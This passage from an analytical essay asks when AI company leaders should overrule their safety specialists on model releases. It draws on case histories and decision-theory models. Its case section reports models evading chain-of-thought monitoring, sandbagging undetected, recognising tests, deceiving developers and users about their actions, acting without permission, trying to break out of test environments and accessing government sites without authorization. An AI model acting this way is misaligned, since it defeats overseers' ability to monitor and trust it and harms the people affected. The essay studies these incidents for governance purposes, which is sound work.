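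The third episode is the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet its launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Most of the Post's sources were anonymous, including a company representative who conceded that the schedule had been tight. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners.

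The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the testers' first results, based on incomplete data, had suggested the model was safe enough to release. According to the Journal, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, had rated the persuasion risk "medium", a level at which the company's rules then allowed release.

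Executives who launched on the testers' first results weren't going against them, but the schedule left no time for the second results, which might have supported an objection. Such a schedule suits anyone who would rather not overrule a specialist, whether or not they intended it. It also leaves much less of a record than the 2025 update did, because nobody reads a warning and decides against it.

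### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released the frontier model GPT-6 Astra and abandoned the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The two decisions are useful to compare because the same company made them in the same month, and its researchers had voiced worries about both models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later than planned. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the model. The company spent the following weeks strengthening the safeguards, and its own tests indicated that this worked. On a set of prompts designed to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave each model an opportunity to break into the systems around a hacking task instead of solving it.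 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs and Astra in none.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning they produce before acting. It reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also said that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

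OpenAI gave more detail about who decided in the system card than in its announcements. It wrote that an internal Safeguards Report had informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. So the formal review process was followed, and leadership made the final decision. The wording suggests that the advisory group also recommended release, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the group was unanimous, or whether the people who ran the monitoring tests agreed with it.

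Some of OpenAI's own specialists were uneasy. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quoted two of them by name. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he was "deeply worried" about the trend toward less readable reasoning, because OpenAI's safety strategy currently has no good substitute for readable reasoning. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, said he was very worried that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. Employees rarely voice such worries publicly, under their own names, about a model their employer has just launched, so I take these statements seriously as evidence of what they believed.

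It is weaker evidence that OpenAI overruled them. Neither quotation includes advice against releasing Astra or shows what Korbak or Williams told the SAG beforehand. Korbak's worry was about a trend, which is compatible with thinking that this model was safe enough. Leadership clearly knew about the monitoring problem, since OpenAI published it on the day of the launch. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a specialist advised against the release and was overruled.

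Outside specialists also had doubts. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, found that Astra often recognized when it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were therefore not much evidence either way about the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulation resembling that summer's hacking incidents. The model wrote malicious code and invented identities to deceive software developers, sometimes after explicit instructions not to use the internet. The institute noted that Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might not do the same in the real world. But other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking actions that had real effects.

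Apollo's caveat is difficult for a later reviewer to handle. Apollo said that passing its tests meant little, not that Astra had failed them, so a chief executive who releases the model anyway hasn't contradicted any finding. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI itself strengthened its wording by adding to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

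Transformer reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch event that the company would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor them fell below a certain level. He didn't specify the level. If OpenAI had written one down before testing Astra, outsiders could now check whether the release went against it.

The public evidence indicates only that GPT-6 Astra was released when its specialists' doubts were openly known. We would need to know what the SAG heard, and from whom, to say that it was released over their objections.

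### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision on its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was easier. The company had planned to launch it in October. On September 28, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was dropping the model because of concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive about which actions it had or hadn't taken, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

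OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and stopping it from being lazy when the task gets difficult (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Zeff's account of a cancelled release seems closer to what happened than the Associated Press's description of a delay, because the company said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

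Jain's statement indicates that the head of the safety team agreed with the decision. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, likewise attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The specialists objected and the company listened, so this was a fairly expensive hold but not a blocking veto. OpenAI didn't say who made the decision. Under its framework, that would be the chief executive or a delegate, and Jain could have been the delegate.

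OpenAI's leaders also had other reasons to be careful that week. The company had paused training of its most advanced models a few days earlier, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. I don't think the safety concerns were a pretext, because the test results were specific and embarrassing. But we can't infer much from the decision about whether OpenAI would hold a model back on its researchers' advice without these other pressures.

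The two Astra decisions are only partial evidence that OpenAI learned its lesson from the sycophancy episode. In 2025 the company promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it didn't launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which was deceptive. But it also made a harder promise, to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the numbers look good. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't test that promise because its numbers were bad.

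GPT-6 Astra came closer to testing the 2025 commitment. Its alignment scores were excellent, but some of the people who knew most about the model doubted the scores. OpenAI released it anyway. The parallel with GPT-4o isn't exact, since the loss of monitorability was itself a measured result, and OpenAI added safeguards in response. Still, OpenAI followed the headline test results in all three decisions. Three decisions are too few to establish a habit, but I'd want to see a case where OpenAI acted on an expert's doubts despite good scores before concluding that the commitment has much effect.

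### Has a company ever blocked a model that its specialists cleared?

The best-known possible example is LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had running well before ChatGPT appeared. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two engineers who worked on LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to let outsiders use it. Executives repeatedly refused, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

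The engineers knew LaMDA far better than the executives did, so in a loose sense people with less information blocked people with more. Whether it was a blocking veto depends on what Google's safety reviewers thought, and there's no good evidence that they had cleared the model for release. In their own paper from early 2022, the researchers reported that it still fell short of human levels on safety and on backing up its claims with sources. The engineers had also built the model and wanted to ship it, so they weren't quite in the same position as reviewers whose job was to look for its faults.

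Google's executives had commercial reasons for caution too. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, said at a staff meeting in December 2022 that the company faced much more reputational risk than a small startup. A few months later Google launched Bard, which initially ran on a version of LaMDA. The model had improved in the meantime, but ChatGPT's release probably explains more of the change. If the earlier refusals had rested only on safety evidence, a competitor's launch shouldn't have made much difference.

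Other withheld models are even weaker examples of a company overruling its specialists. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, but its own researchers argued for caution, and the company released the model that November. Kobie also mentions Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to approved organizations, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic's specialists wanted a wider release.

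Companies also build many models that they never intend to release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Counting every unreleased model as a veto would therefore include many that nobody vetoed.

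The public record contains no clear case of an AI company's leaders blocking a model that its safety specialists had cleared. Such decisions may be very rare, because a company that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong commercial reason to release it once its own testers say it's safe. They may also happen without becoming public.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with the companies' internal discussions, who described a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives over how fast to go and whether people can keep control of the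 models. One of the main worries was that models can now recognize tests and behave differently during them.

More than 20 interviews is a lot for a story of this kind, and the worry about tests matches what Apollo had already said publicly about Astra. But the sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The researchers also disagreed, with some thinking people could keep control even if the models became much more capable and others wanting to pause training.

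These doubts don't yet amount to a case of an executive overruling specialists on a release, because the models were unreleased. If the companies keep them internal, they will have done part of what the worried researchers wanted. The current disagreement is about training and internal use, where an executive can go against specialists without approving a release. Anthropic conceded to Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

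Some leaders who overrule their specialists may share the specialists' doubts. In a September 2026 story about an Anthropic researcher's resignation, Fortune (2026) quoted a speaker named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. If Marks is right, better reports from the testers wouldn't change those leaders' decisions much.

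Departures are harder to interpret than quotations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. People may resign because they lost an argument about a release or because they had a better offer, so their leaving isn't evidence that anybody overruled them unless they say that's why they left.

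### Which cases become public

The cases look like this when sorted by the test for overruling:

| Case | What the company did | Where the account comes from | What specialists thought | Did the company overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India, 2022 | Tested it on the public | Named witness; Microsoft later confirmed the main facts | No known view | No; it skipped a review |
| LaMDA, before 2022 | Held it back | News reports | Its builders wanted a release; no known clearance from safety reviewers | Not shown |
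| Bard, 2023 | Released it | Anonymous sources; the director disputes their account | Two reviewers advised against launching | Probably, at the director's level |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Released it | Mostly anonymous sources | First results favored release | No; it rushed the testing |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Released it, then withdrew it | The company's admission | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Yes, though the doubts were mild |
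| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Released it | Company documents; named employees | Public worries, but no known advice against release | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held it back | The company's statement; news reports | Raised the concerns themselves | No; it followed them |

The table's two strongest candidates for overruling are both releases, and OpenAI has admitted that one of them was a mistake. Because of how cases get into the table, it can't show that leaders who go against their specialists are usually wrong.

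When a company overrules its testers and the model misbehaves, users complain, employees talk to journalists and the company has to explain itself. OpenAI published its frank account of the sycophancy episode after it had already withdrawn the update, when silence would have looked worse. If nothing bad happens, there is nothing to report, and even the testers may not want to talk about it, since it would show that they worried too much.

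Suppose a company's leaders overruled their specialists 50 times and were right 45 times. If 60% of the mistakes become public but only 2% of the good decisions do, outsiders will hear about three mistakes and roughly one good decision. They might conclude that the leaders are wrong three times out of four, when the true rate is one in ten. These numbers are invented, and the real error rate could be far higher. The seven cases in the table are compatible with both a low error rate and a high one.

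Decisions to hold a model back become public for different reasons. Companies have good reason to publicize the ones that make them look responsible, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of a White House meeting. They have little reason to announce that a nervous executive shelved a model every tester had approved, and if that executive was wrong, the people who would have benefited from the model don't complain to newspapers.

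The LaMDA dispute is an exception because it became public, and the circumstances were unusual. The engineers who lost the argument had left to start a competing company, and by the time the story appeared, ChatGPT had made Google's caution look like an expensive mistake. If an executive had quietly ignored a safety tester's decision to clear a model, the tester would probably just have moved on to the next one.

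## When does a second reviewer with less information improve the decision?

A second reviewer who knows less than the specialists can still improve the decision, but only if they notice some dangers the specialists miss and the company considers one kind of mistake much worse than the other. Whether a particular reviewer does enough good to outweigh the mistakes they add is largely a matter of arithmetic, which economists worked out decades ago while studying firms, committees and elections.

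### Everyone must approve, or anyone can

People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that the way an organization arranges its reviewers affects how these errors add up. In what the paper calls a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a *polyarchy* one approval is enough.

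If every stage must approve a model (a hierarchy), adding a stage makes it less likely that an unsafe model is released and more likely that a safe one is blocked. If approval from any one stage is enough (a polyarchy), adding a stage has the opposite effect. Giving a reviewer a veto therefore turns an approval chain into a hierarchy, while giving a reviewer the power to release a model over objections turns it into a polyarchy.

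The two arrangements also create different amounts of work. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz point out that the upper levels of a hierarchy look only at what the lower levels have approved. A chief executive with a veto has to consider every model the specialists clear, while one who can only overrule their objections has to consider just the models they object to, which are probably far fewer.

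### A worked example

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 models for release, of which 100 are unsafe. (No company has this many, but the large number avoids fractions.) The specialists catch 80% of the unsafe models and clear 90% of the safe ones. The later reviewer catches 60% of the unsafe models and clears 70% of the safe ones. For now, assume their errors are independent, so the later reviewer is no worse at judging the models the specialists got wrong than at judging the rest.

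If the specialists decide alone, they miss 20 of the 100 unsafe models and block 90 of the 900 safe ones.

If the later reviewer has a veto, they see every model the specialists cleared. They block 12 of the 20 unsafe models and 243 of the 810 safe ones. The company ends up with 8 wrongful releases and 333 wrongful blocks in total.

If the reviewer can instead release models over the specialists' objections, the reviewer releases 63 of the 90 safe models that the specialists blocked, but also 32 of the 80 unsafe models that they caught. This brings the total of wrongful releases to 52 and leaves 27 wrongful blocks.

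The veto prevents 12 wrongful releases but adds 243 wrongful blocks, so it improves decisions only if a wrongful release is more than about 20 times as bad as a wrongful block (243 ÷ 12). The power to release over objection prevents 63 wrongful blocks but adds 32 wrongful releases, so it improves decisions only if a wrongful release is less than about twice as bad as a wrongful block (63 ÷ 32).

| Who decides | Wrongful releases | Wrongful blocks | Best if a wrongful release costs |
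|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 20 | 90 | 2 to 20 times a wrongful block |
| Both must approve | 8 | 333 | 20 to 71 times |
| Either can approve | 52 | 27 | 0.6 to 2 times |
| Later reviewer alone | 40 | 270 | Never |

Above 71 times, the company should release nothing, because even the models that both reviewers cleared are too risky. Below 0.6 times, it should release everything without testing.

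The bottom row matters because anyone with an unrestricted final say, including OpenAI's chief executive, can release or block a model against advice. If the reviewer in the example overruled the specialists at every disagreement, the specialists' work would make no difference to what the company released. The company would make 40 wrongful releases and 270 wrongful blocks, more of each than if it had followed the specialists. A reviewer like this one might reasonably use the veto or release over objection, but doing both is unjustified, however much worse one kind of error is than the other.

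A better second reviewer changes the figures a lot. If the second reviewer were a team as good as the specialists, with independent errors, its veto would be worthwhile once a wrongful release was about 5 times as bad as a wrongful block. Adding a third team of the same quality would be worthwhile only if a wrongful release was more than about 23 times as bad, because by then few unsafe models would remain among the hundreds of safe ones it could block by mistake. A long approval chain therefore needs a stronger justification than a short one, even if every reviewer in it is excellent.

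### What a disagreement says about the model

Someone looking at one model gets the same answer from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

Before any review, a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The specialists clear 830 models, of which 20 are unsafe, so their clearance lowers that chance to 2.4%. The later reviewer objects to 255 of the cleared models, and 12 of those 255 are unsafe, so an objection raises the chance to 4.7%. That is about double the chance after clearance alone, but still less than half the original 10%.

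The specialists object to 170 models, of which 80 (47%) are unsafe. The later reviewer would clear 95 of those 170, and 32 of the 95 are unsafe, so a company that releases one of them over the specialists' objection takes a 33.7% risk that it is unsafe.

These percentages and the cost ratios express the same result. If a wrongful release costs 20 times as much as a wrongful block, the company should block any model whose risk is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

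The answer depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. Keeping both reviewers' abilities the same and changing only that share gives these break-even points:

| Share of models that are unsafe | A veto pays if a wrongful release costs more than | Releasing over objection pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 223 times a wrongful block | 22 times |
| 10% | 20 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 5 times | 0.5 times |

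In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz combine the share of bad projects and the loss from accepting one into a single number. For AI releases, this number would be the share of unsafe models times the loss from releasing one, divided by the share of safe models times the loss from blocking one. When it equals 1, releasing a random, untested model would bring neither a gain nor a loss on average. The higher the number, the more approvals a company should require.

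The share of harmful models and the damage from releasing one must therefore refer to the same kind of harm. Hardly anyone thinks one in ten candidate models would kill thousands of people, so the example's 10% shouldn't be combined with the kind of catastrophe OpenAI calls severe harm. Such a catastrophe might easily do a thousand times as much damage as a month's delay, and combining it with the 10% would imply that the company should never release anything. If the share were one in a thousand, the veto in the example would be worthwhile once a wrongful release did about 2,250 times as much damage as a wrongful block. For a milder fault such as sycophancy, one in ten may be realistic, but each wrongful release would also do much less damage.

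The harm from a wrongful block also varies. If a veto means three more weeks of testing, it does little harm, and a ratio of 20 isn't hard to reach. The same veto needs much better evidence if it means abandoning a useful model.

### How much each opinion should count

With more than two reviewers, the company needs a way to combine opinions of unequal quality. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied groups whose members want the same thing but differ in how often they are right. If the two options are equally likely to be correct and members make independent errors, the best rule is a weighted vote. A member who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds that they are right.

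The weight is the logarithm of the odds because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Somebody who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.2, while somebody who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3 and a weight of 0.85. Two people at 70% who agree have less combined weight than one person at 90%, but three have more.

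An ordinary majority vote ignores differences in members' accuracy and can do worse than the best member alone. In *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show that in a group of three, the expert should decide alone if the expert's odds of being right exceed the other two members' odds multiplied together. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right only 86.8% of the time. If the colleagues are each right 80% of the time, the vote is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than the expert alone.

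Safe and unsafe models aren't equally common, and people may be better at spotting one than the other. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) use weights that allow for this in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*. In the worked example, the specialists object to 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so an objection from them multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 8, and a clearance multiplies those odds by about 0.22. The ratio of these two numbers, 36, measures how informative the specialists are. The later reviewer's ratio is 3.5. The weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 3.6 for the specialists and 1.25 for the reviewer.

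This explains why the later reviewer shouldn't have the last word in both directions. With only two judges, the one with weaker evidence may deserve a say, depending on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. But only the judge with stronger evidence should be able to overrule the other in both directions. Three independent later reviewers of this quality would all have to agree to outweigh the specialists. If all three objected to a model that the specialists had cleared, the risk would be 16.5%, slightly higher than the 14.2% for a model that the specialists opposed and all three had cleared.

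To set these weights, the company has to know how good each person's judgment is. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich observe that others can assess an opinion by its content when it rests on facts, but have to go by the person's reputation or credentials when it rests on gut feeling. A virologist can show a committee the dangerous protocol written by Kestrel, the invented model from earlier. The testers who found the 2025 update to GPT-4o slightly off had to rely mostly on their track record.

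All these rules also reduce each opinion to a yes or a no. Sah and Stiglitz do this deliberately, because sharing everything each person knows would take too much effort. But it discards information that a company could keep with little effort. Suppose the specialists' 830 clearances include 605 confident ones, of which 5 are unsafe, and 225 borderline ones, of which 15 are unsafe. If the later reviewer uses the veto only on borderline clearances, it does more good than harm once a wrongful release is 7 times as harmful as a wrongful block. On confident clearances, that threshold rises to 60 times. If specialists mark which clearances were close, the reviewer can see where a second opinion is most likely to help.

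### Why a poorly informed voter may do better to abstain

The later reviewer in the example is right 69% of the time, so it might seem wasteful to ignore their opinion at any cost ratio. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, explain why it may not be. (The article appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1996.)

"The Swing Voter's Curse" describes an election between the status quo and an alternative. Every voter wants whichever is really better. At least one voter knows which that is, and the rest know only that there is a 90% chance it's the status quo. Voting for the status quo looks like the obvious choice for the uninformed voters.

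A vote matters only if it changes the result. If all the other uninformed voters choose the status quo, nobody votes for the alternative unless the informed voters know that it's better. So an uninformed vote for the status quo can change the result only when the status quo is the wrong choice. Uninformed voters shouldn't all switch to the alternative, because it is probably worse. They do best to abstain and let the informed voters decide, even though voting is no burden and they are nearly sure which choice is right.

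A reviewer with a veto is in a similar position, because a veto changes the outcome only when the specialists have cleared the model. Suppose a wrongful release is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, so the company should release any model whose risk is below 10%. If the reviewer dislikes a model, that reaction alone puts the risk at 18%, which would justify a veto. But if the specialists have cleared the model, the risk is only 4.7%, and a veto would be a mistake.

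The same reviewer could also wrongly approve a model over the specialists' objections. When the reviewer likes a model, the risk based on their reaction alone is 6%, well below the limit, but it is 33.7% if the specialists have objected. So a chief executive who asks only "does this look safe to me?" would overrule the specialists at every disagreement, and at this cost ratio it would be a bad bet each time. Someone holding a veto would do better to ask whether their doubt is strong enough to change the decision, given that the specialists examined the model and were satisfied.

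Deferring can be harder when several people vote. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee of three in which one member is never wrong and each of the others errs a third of the time. Under majority voting, the committee is right eight times in nine. If one weaker member ignores their own judgment and always votes yes, the committee is right only five times in six. If one weaker member always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the committee is always right. A less-informed director who wants to defer to an expert on the same committee may therefore need to know how the other directors plan to vote.

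The argument for abstaining is strongest when somebody knows the answer, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume. Specialists who test AI models don't, and in the example a veto is worthwhile above a ratio of 20 because of their misses. The argument also depends on everybody wanting the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model includes partisans, who vote for their side whatever the facts are, and nobody on the other side has reason to defer to them. If a chief executive believes that the testers would block any model with the slightest flaw, the executive and the testers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, and knowing more about biology doesn't entitle the testers to settle that. Executives also overrule specialists for many other reasons, some of them much harder to justify.

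### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the specialists' errors, which is optimistic for a reviewer who works mainly from the specialists' report. If Kestrel's score is too low because it abandoned 40 tasks, everyone who reads the report sees the same misleading score. Even an executive who studies the one-page summary carefully is likely to be wrong about the same models as the specialists.

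Medicine has data on whether a second check helps. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients in Oxford who took the same bowel-cancer test twice. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers and the second missed the same one, so acting on a positive result from either test still caught only 90%. If the two tests' errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 99%. The repeat test also added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but a test that is bad at detecting certain cancers could easily miss them again when repeated.

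In the worked example, the veto is valuable because the later reviewer catches 12 of the 20 unsafe models that the specialists miss. Suppose instead that the reviewer relies on the specialists' summary and catches only 6 of them. The reviewer's overall accuracy is still 60% on unsafe models and 70% on safe ones, but more of their correct objections are to models that the specialists had already stopped. They also object to 216 of the safe models that the specialists cleared.

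The veto now prevents 6 wrongful releases and adds 216 wrongful blocks, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than 36 times as bad as a wrongful block. Above about 42 times, the company shouldn't release even the models that both reviewers cleared. This reviewer's veto is therefore the best policy only in the range 36–42, down from 20–71. The correlation between the reviewers' errors is only about 0.3 for unsafe models and 0.2 for safe ones, well below the 0.67 and 0.48 that Fanshawe and colleagues found between the repeated bowel tests.

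Adding more reviewers of this kind doesn't solve the problem. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For example, if a company averages numerical estimates from equally good advisers whose errors all correlate at 0.5, even a very large group is worth no more than two independent advisers. A committee, an executive and a board that all rely on one test report may therefore provide little more of a check than one of them would alone.

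*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the research, reports that when one hospital nurse checks another's work, the second usually knows what the first expects to find. It found that such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

In their 1984 paper, Nitzan and Paroush proved more generally that if people's abilities stay the same and the group weighs opinions in the best way, letting some members follow others never improves the group's decision and can make it worse. This is compatible with the advice to abstain, though it sounds like the opposite. Ideally, a company would collect the less-informed reviewer's view before that person hears the specialists' conclusion, then give it the small weight it deserves. If the reviewer has adjusted their view to match the specialists', the company can't tell what the reviewer noticed independently.

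The theorem leaves out learning, an important exception. A reviewer who reads the specialists' reasoning may get better at judging models, and may notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. They can't do either if they read only a summary that states the conclusion.

### Reviewers who see something different

A reviewer can be worse than another overall and still be more useful as a second check. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of unsafe models and another catches only 40%, while both clear 70% of the safe ones. The weaker reviewer knows nothing about biology or hacking but knows what the company plans to do with each model, which nobody told the testers. Most of the unsafe models that the testers missed are dangerous because the company will let customers retrain them, which can remove the safeguards.

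Suppose this reviewer catches 16 of the 20 unsafe models that the specialists miss, but does no better than chance on the 80 that the specialists catch. The reviewer's veto cuts wrongful releases from 20 to 4 and adds 243 wrongful blocks, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful release is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful block. That threshold was 20 for the more accurate reviewer in the original example and 36 for the one who worked from the summary.

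The useful measure of a second reviewer is how many of the specialists' misses they would catch, which overall accuracy may not show. A second biologist reading the same transcripts may add less than a lawyer or a security engineer who has seen the launch plan. But this reviewer's objections are valuable only when they come from what the reviewer knows separately. If an executive who knows the launch plan vetoes a model because its biology answers look alarming, the company is again relying on someone who is guessing.

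The same reasoning can justify a release over objection, for example when Kestrel's chief executive knows that only vetted laboratories will have access. An executive who only has a general sense that testers worry too much is much more like the reviewer in the original example, whose clearance left a one-in-three risk.

### The numbers that are missing

Every percentage in the worked example is invented. No AI company appears to have published the real ones, and it isn't clear that any company knows them. To do this calculation for its own approval chain, a company would need to know:

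- what share of the models it considers for release are unsafe, for each kind of harm
- how many unsafe models its specialists miss, and how many safe ones they object to
- the same two rates for each later reviewer
- how often a later reviewer catches what the specialists missed
- how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful block.

The last of these is partly a value judgment, and a company could write down its answer. The others are hard to measure because a company rarely learns whether a model it blocked was safe. In the original example, the company blocks 425 of the 1,000 models when the veto is in place. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a similar problem in screening programs, where doctors often do the definitive examination only on people who test positive. Estimates of a test's accuracy are biased unless researchers correct for the patients nobody examined. Released models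 are also hard to score, since an unsafe one may do no visible harm for years.

The error rates may also change when a company adds a reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz mostly treat them as fixed, but acknowledge that they depend on how an organization is set up. Specialists who know that somebody will check their work might test less thoroughly, or clear a borderline model and leave the hard decision to the next stage. In the original example, the specialists' detection rate would have to fall from 80% to 50% before the company released as many unsafe models as it did without the second reviewer. If the second reviewer works from the summary, a fall to about 71% would be enough.

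It is easier to count how often later reviewers disagree with the specialists, so a company could start there. In the original example, they disagree on 350 of 1,000 models. If a real reviewer disagrees on 5 of 1,000, their veto can prevent at most 5 wrongful releases, however good their judgment is. Frequent disagreement is harder to interpret, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would disagree with the specialists half the time.

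## Why would a reviewer who knows less reject an expert's advice?

Executives often overrule their testers because the evidence reached them in a weak form or because they distrust the people who sent it, and sometimes they are right to overrule them. Economists and psychologists have studied these possibilities for decades, but mostly with bankers, students and imaginary firms. It's therefore clearer that each one happens than how much each matters in a meeting about an AI release.

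### Evidence that won't go into a report

Evidence can be lost because somebody leaves it out of a summary, as with the 40 tasks that the invented model Kestrel abandoned, or because it is hard to put on paper. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, calls information "soft" if only the person who produced it can directly verify it. His example is a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that the president is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can't prove this in a report to head office. A mortgage application is different, because head office can read the applicant's tax returns as well as the officer can.

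Stein uses this to explain why large banks that buy small ones tend to cut lending to small businesses, even though the loans they drop seem to have been profitable on average. The evidence from other industries is rougher. In *Segment information production and the diversification discount*, Garrett found that US firms with more soft information were less likely to have several divisions, but used spending on research and advertising as a proxy for soft information.

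At Kestrel's release meeting, a red-teamer says that after three weeks with the model, she thinks it gives up when it works out what a task is for. Somebody asks how often this happens, and she doesn't know. The committee has to choose between her impression and the model's score of 58% on 400 tasks, and it chooses the score. OpenAI faced a similar choice with its 2025 update to GPT-4o, between user data and the judgment of testers who found the model slightly off.

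It's hard to blame the committee entirely, because an outsider can't tell a careful impression from a nervous one, and a committee that acted on every impression would be easy to pressure. But whether evidence is soft also depends on who is judging it. A virologist can check a colleague's worry about a laboratory protocol by reading the transcript, while a finance director reading the same transcript would have to take the colleague's word for it. So the less a reviewer knows, the more of the specialists' evidence is soft to them, and the more they rely on evidence that comes with a number.

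### Doubts about the adviser's motives

A chief executive may understand a warning but suspect that the specialists have exaggerated it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed person advising someone with different aims. The adviser reports only a range that contains the truth, even if they know the exact figure.

In a simple version of the model, Kestrel's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the testers know the figure. The chief executive wants the strength of the safeguards to equal the danger, while the testers want it to be 10 points higher. If the chief executive took exact figures at face value, testers who found a danger of 50 would report 60. The chief executive would expect this and subtract 10, so the testers would add 20, and so on until nobody could learn anything from an exact figure.

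The testers can credibly report only that the danger is "low", meaning under 30, or "high", meaning over 30. The chief executive responds by setting safeguards at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. Testers who find a danger of exactly 30 want safeguards of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so they don't care which word they use. Below 30 they prefer safeguards of 15, and above 30 they prefer 65, so they have no reason to lie. If the two sides' aims differed by only 2 points, the testers could use five categories instead of two. If they differed by 25 points or more, the chief executive would learn nothing from the testers.

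Vague advice can therefore come from distrust as well as from poor testing. That vagueness gives the chief executive another reason to rely on their own judgment. This assumes the testers can't prove what they found. If they can show the committee a dangerous protocol that it can check for itself, the problem doesn't arise.

When advice is this vague, it may be better to let the specialists decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed person than by asking that person for advice, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the testers choose Kestrel's safeguards, the chief executive gets safeguards that are always 10 points too strong. If the chief executive chooses after hearing "low" or "high", the typical error is about 18 points. Choosing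 50 without asking anyone gives a typical error of 29 points, so in this example delegation is better until the two sides' aims differ by about 29 points.

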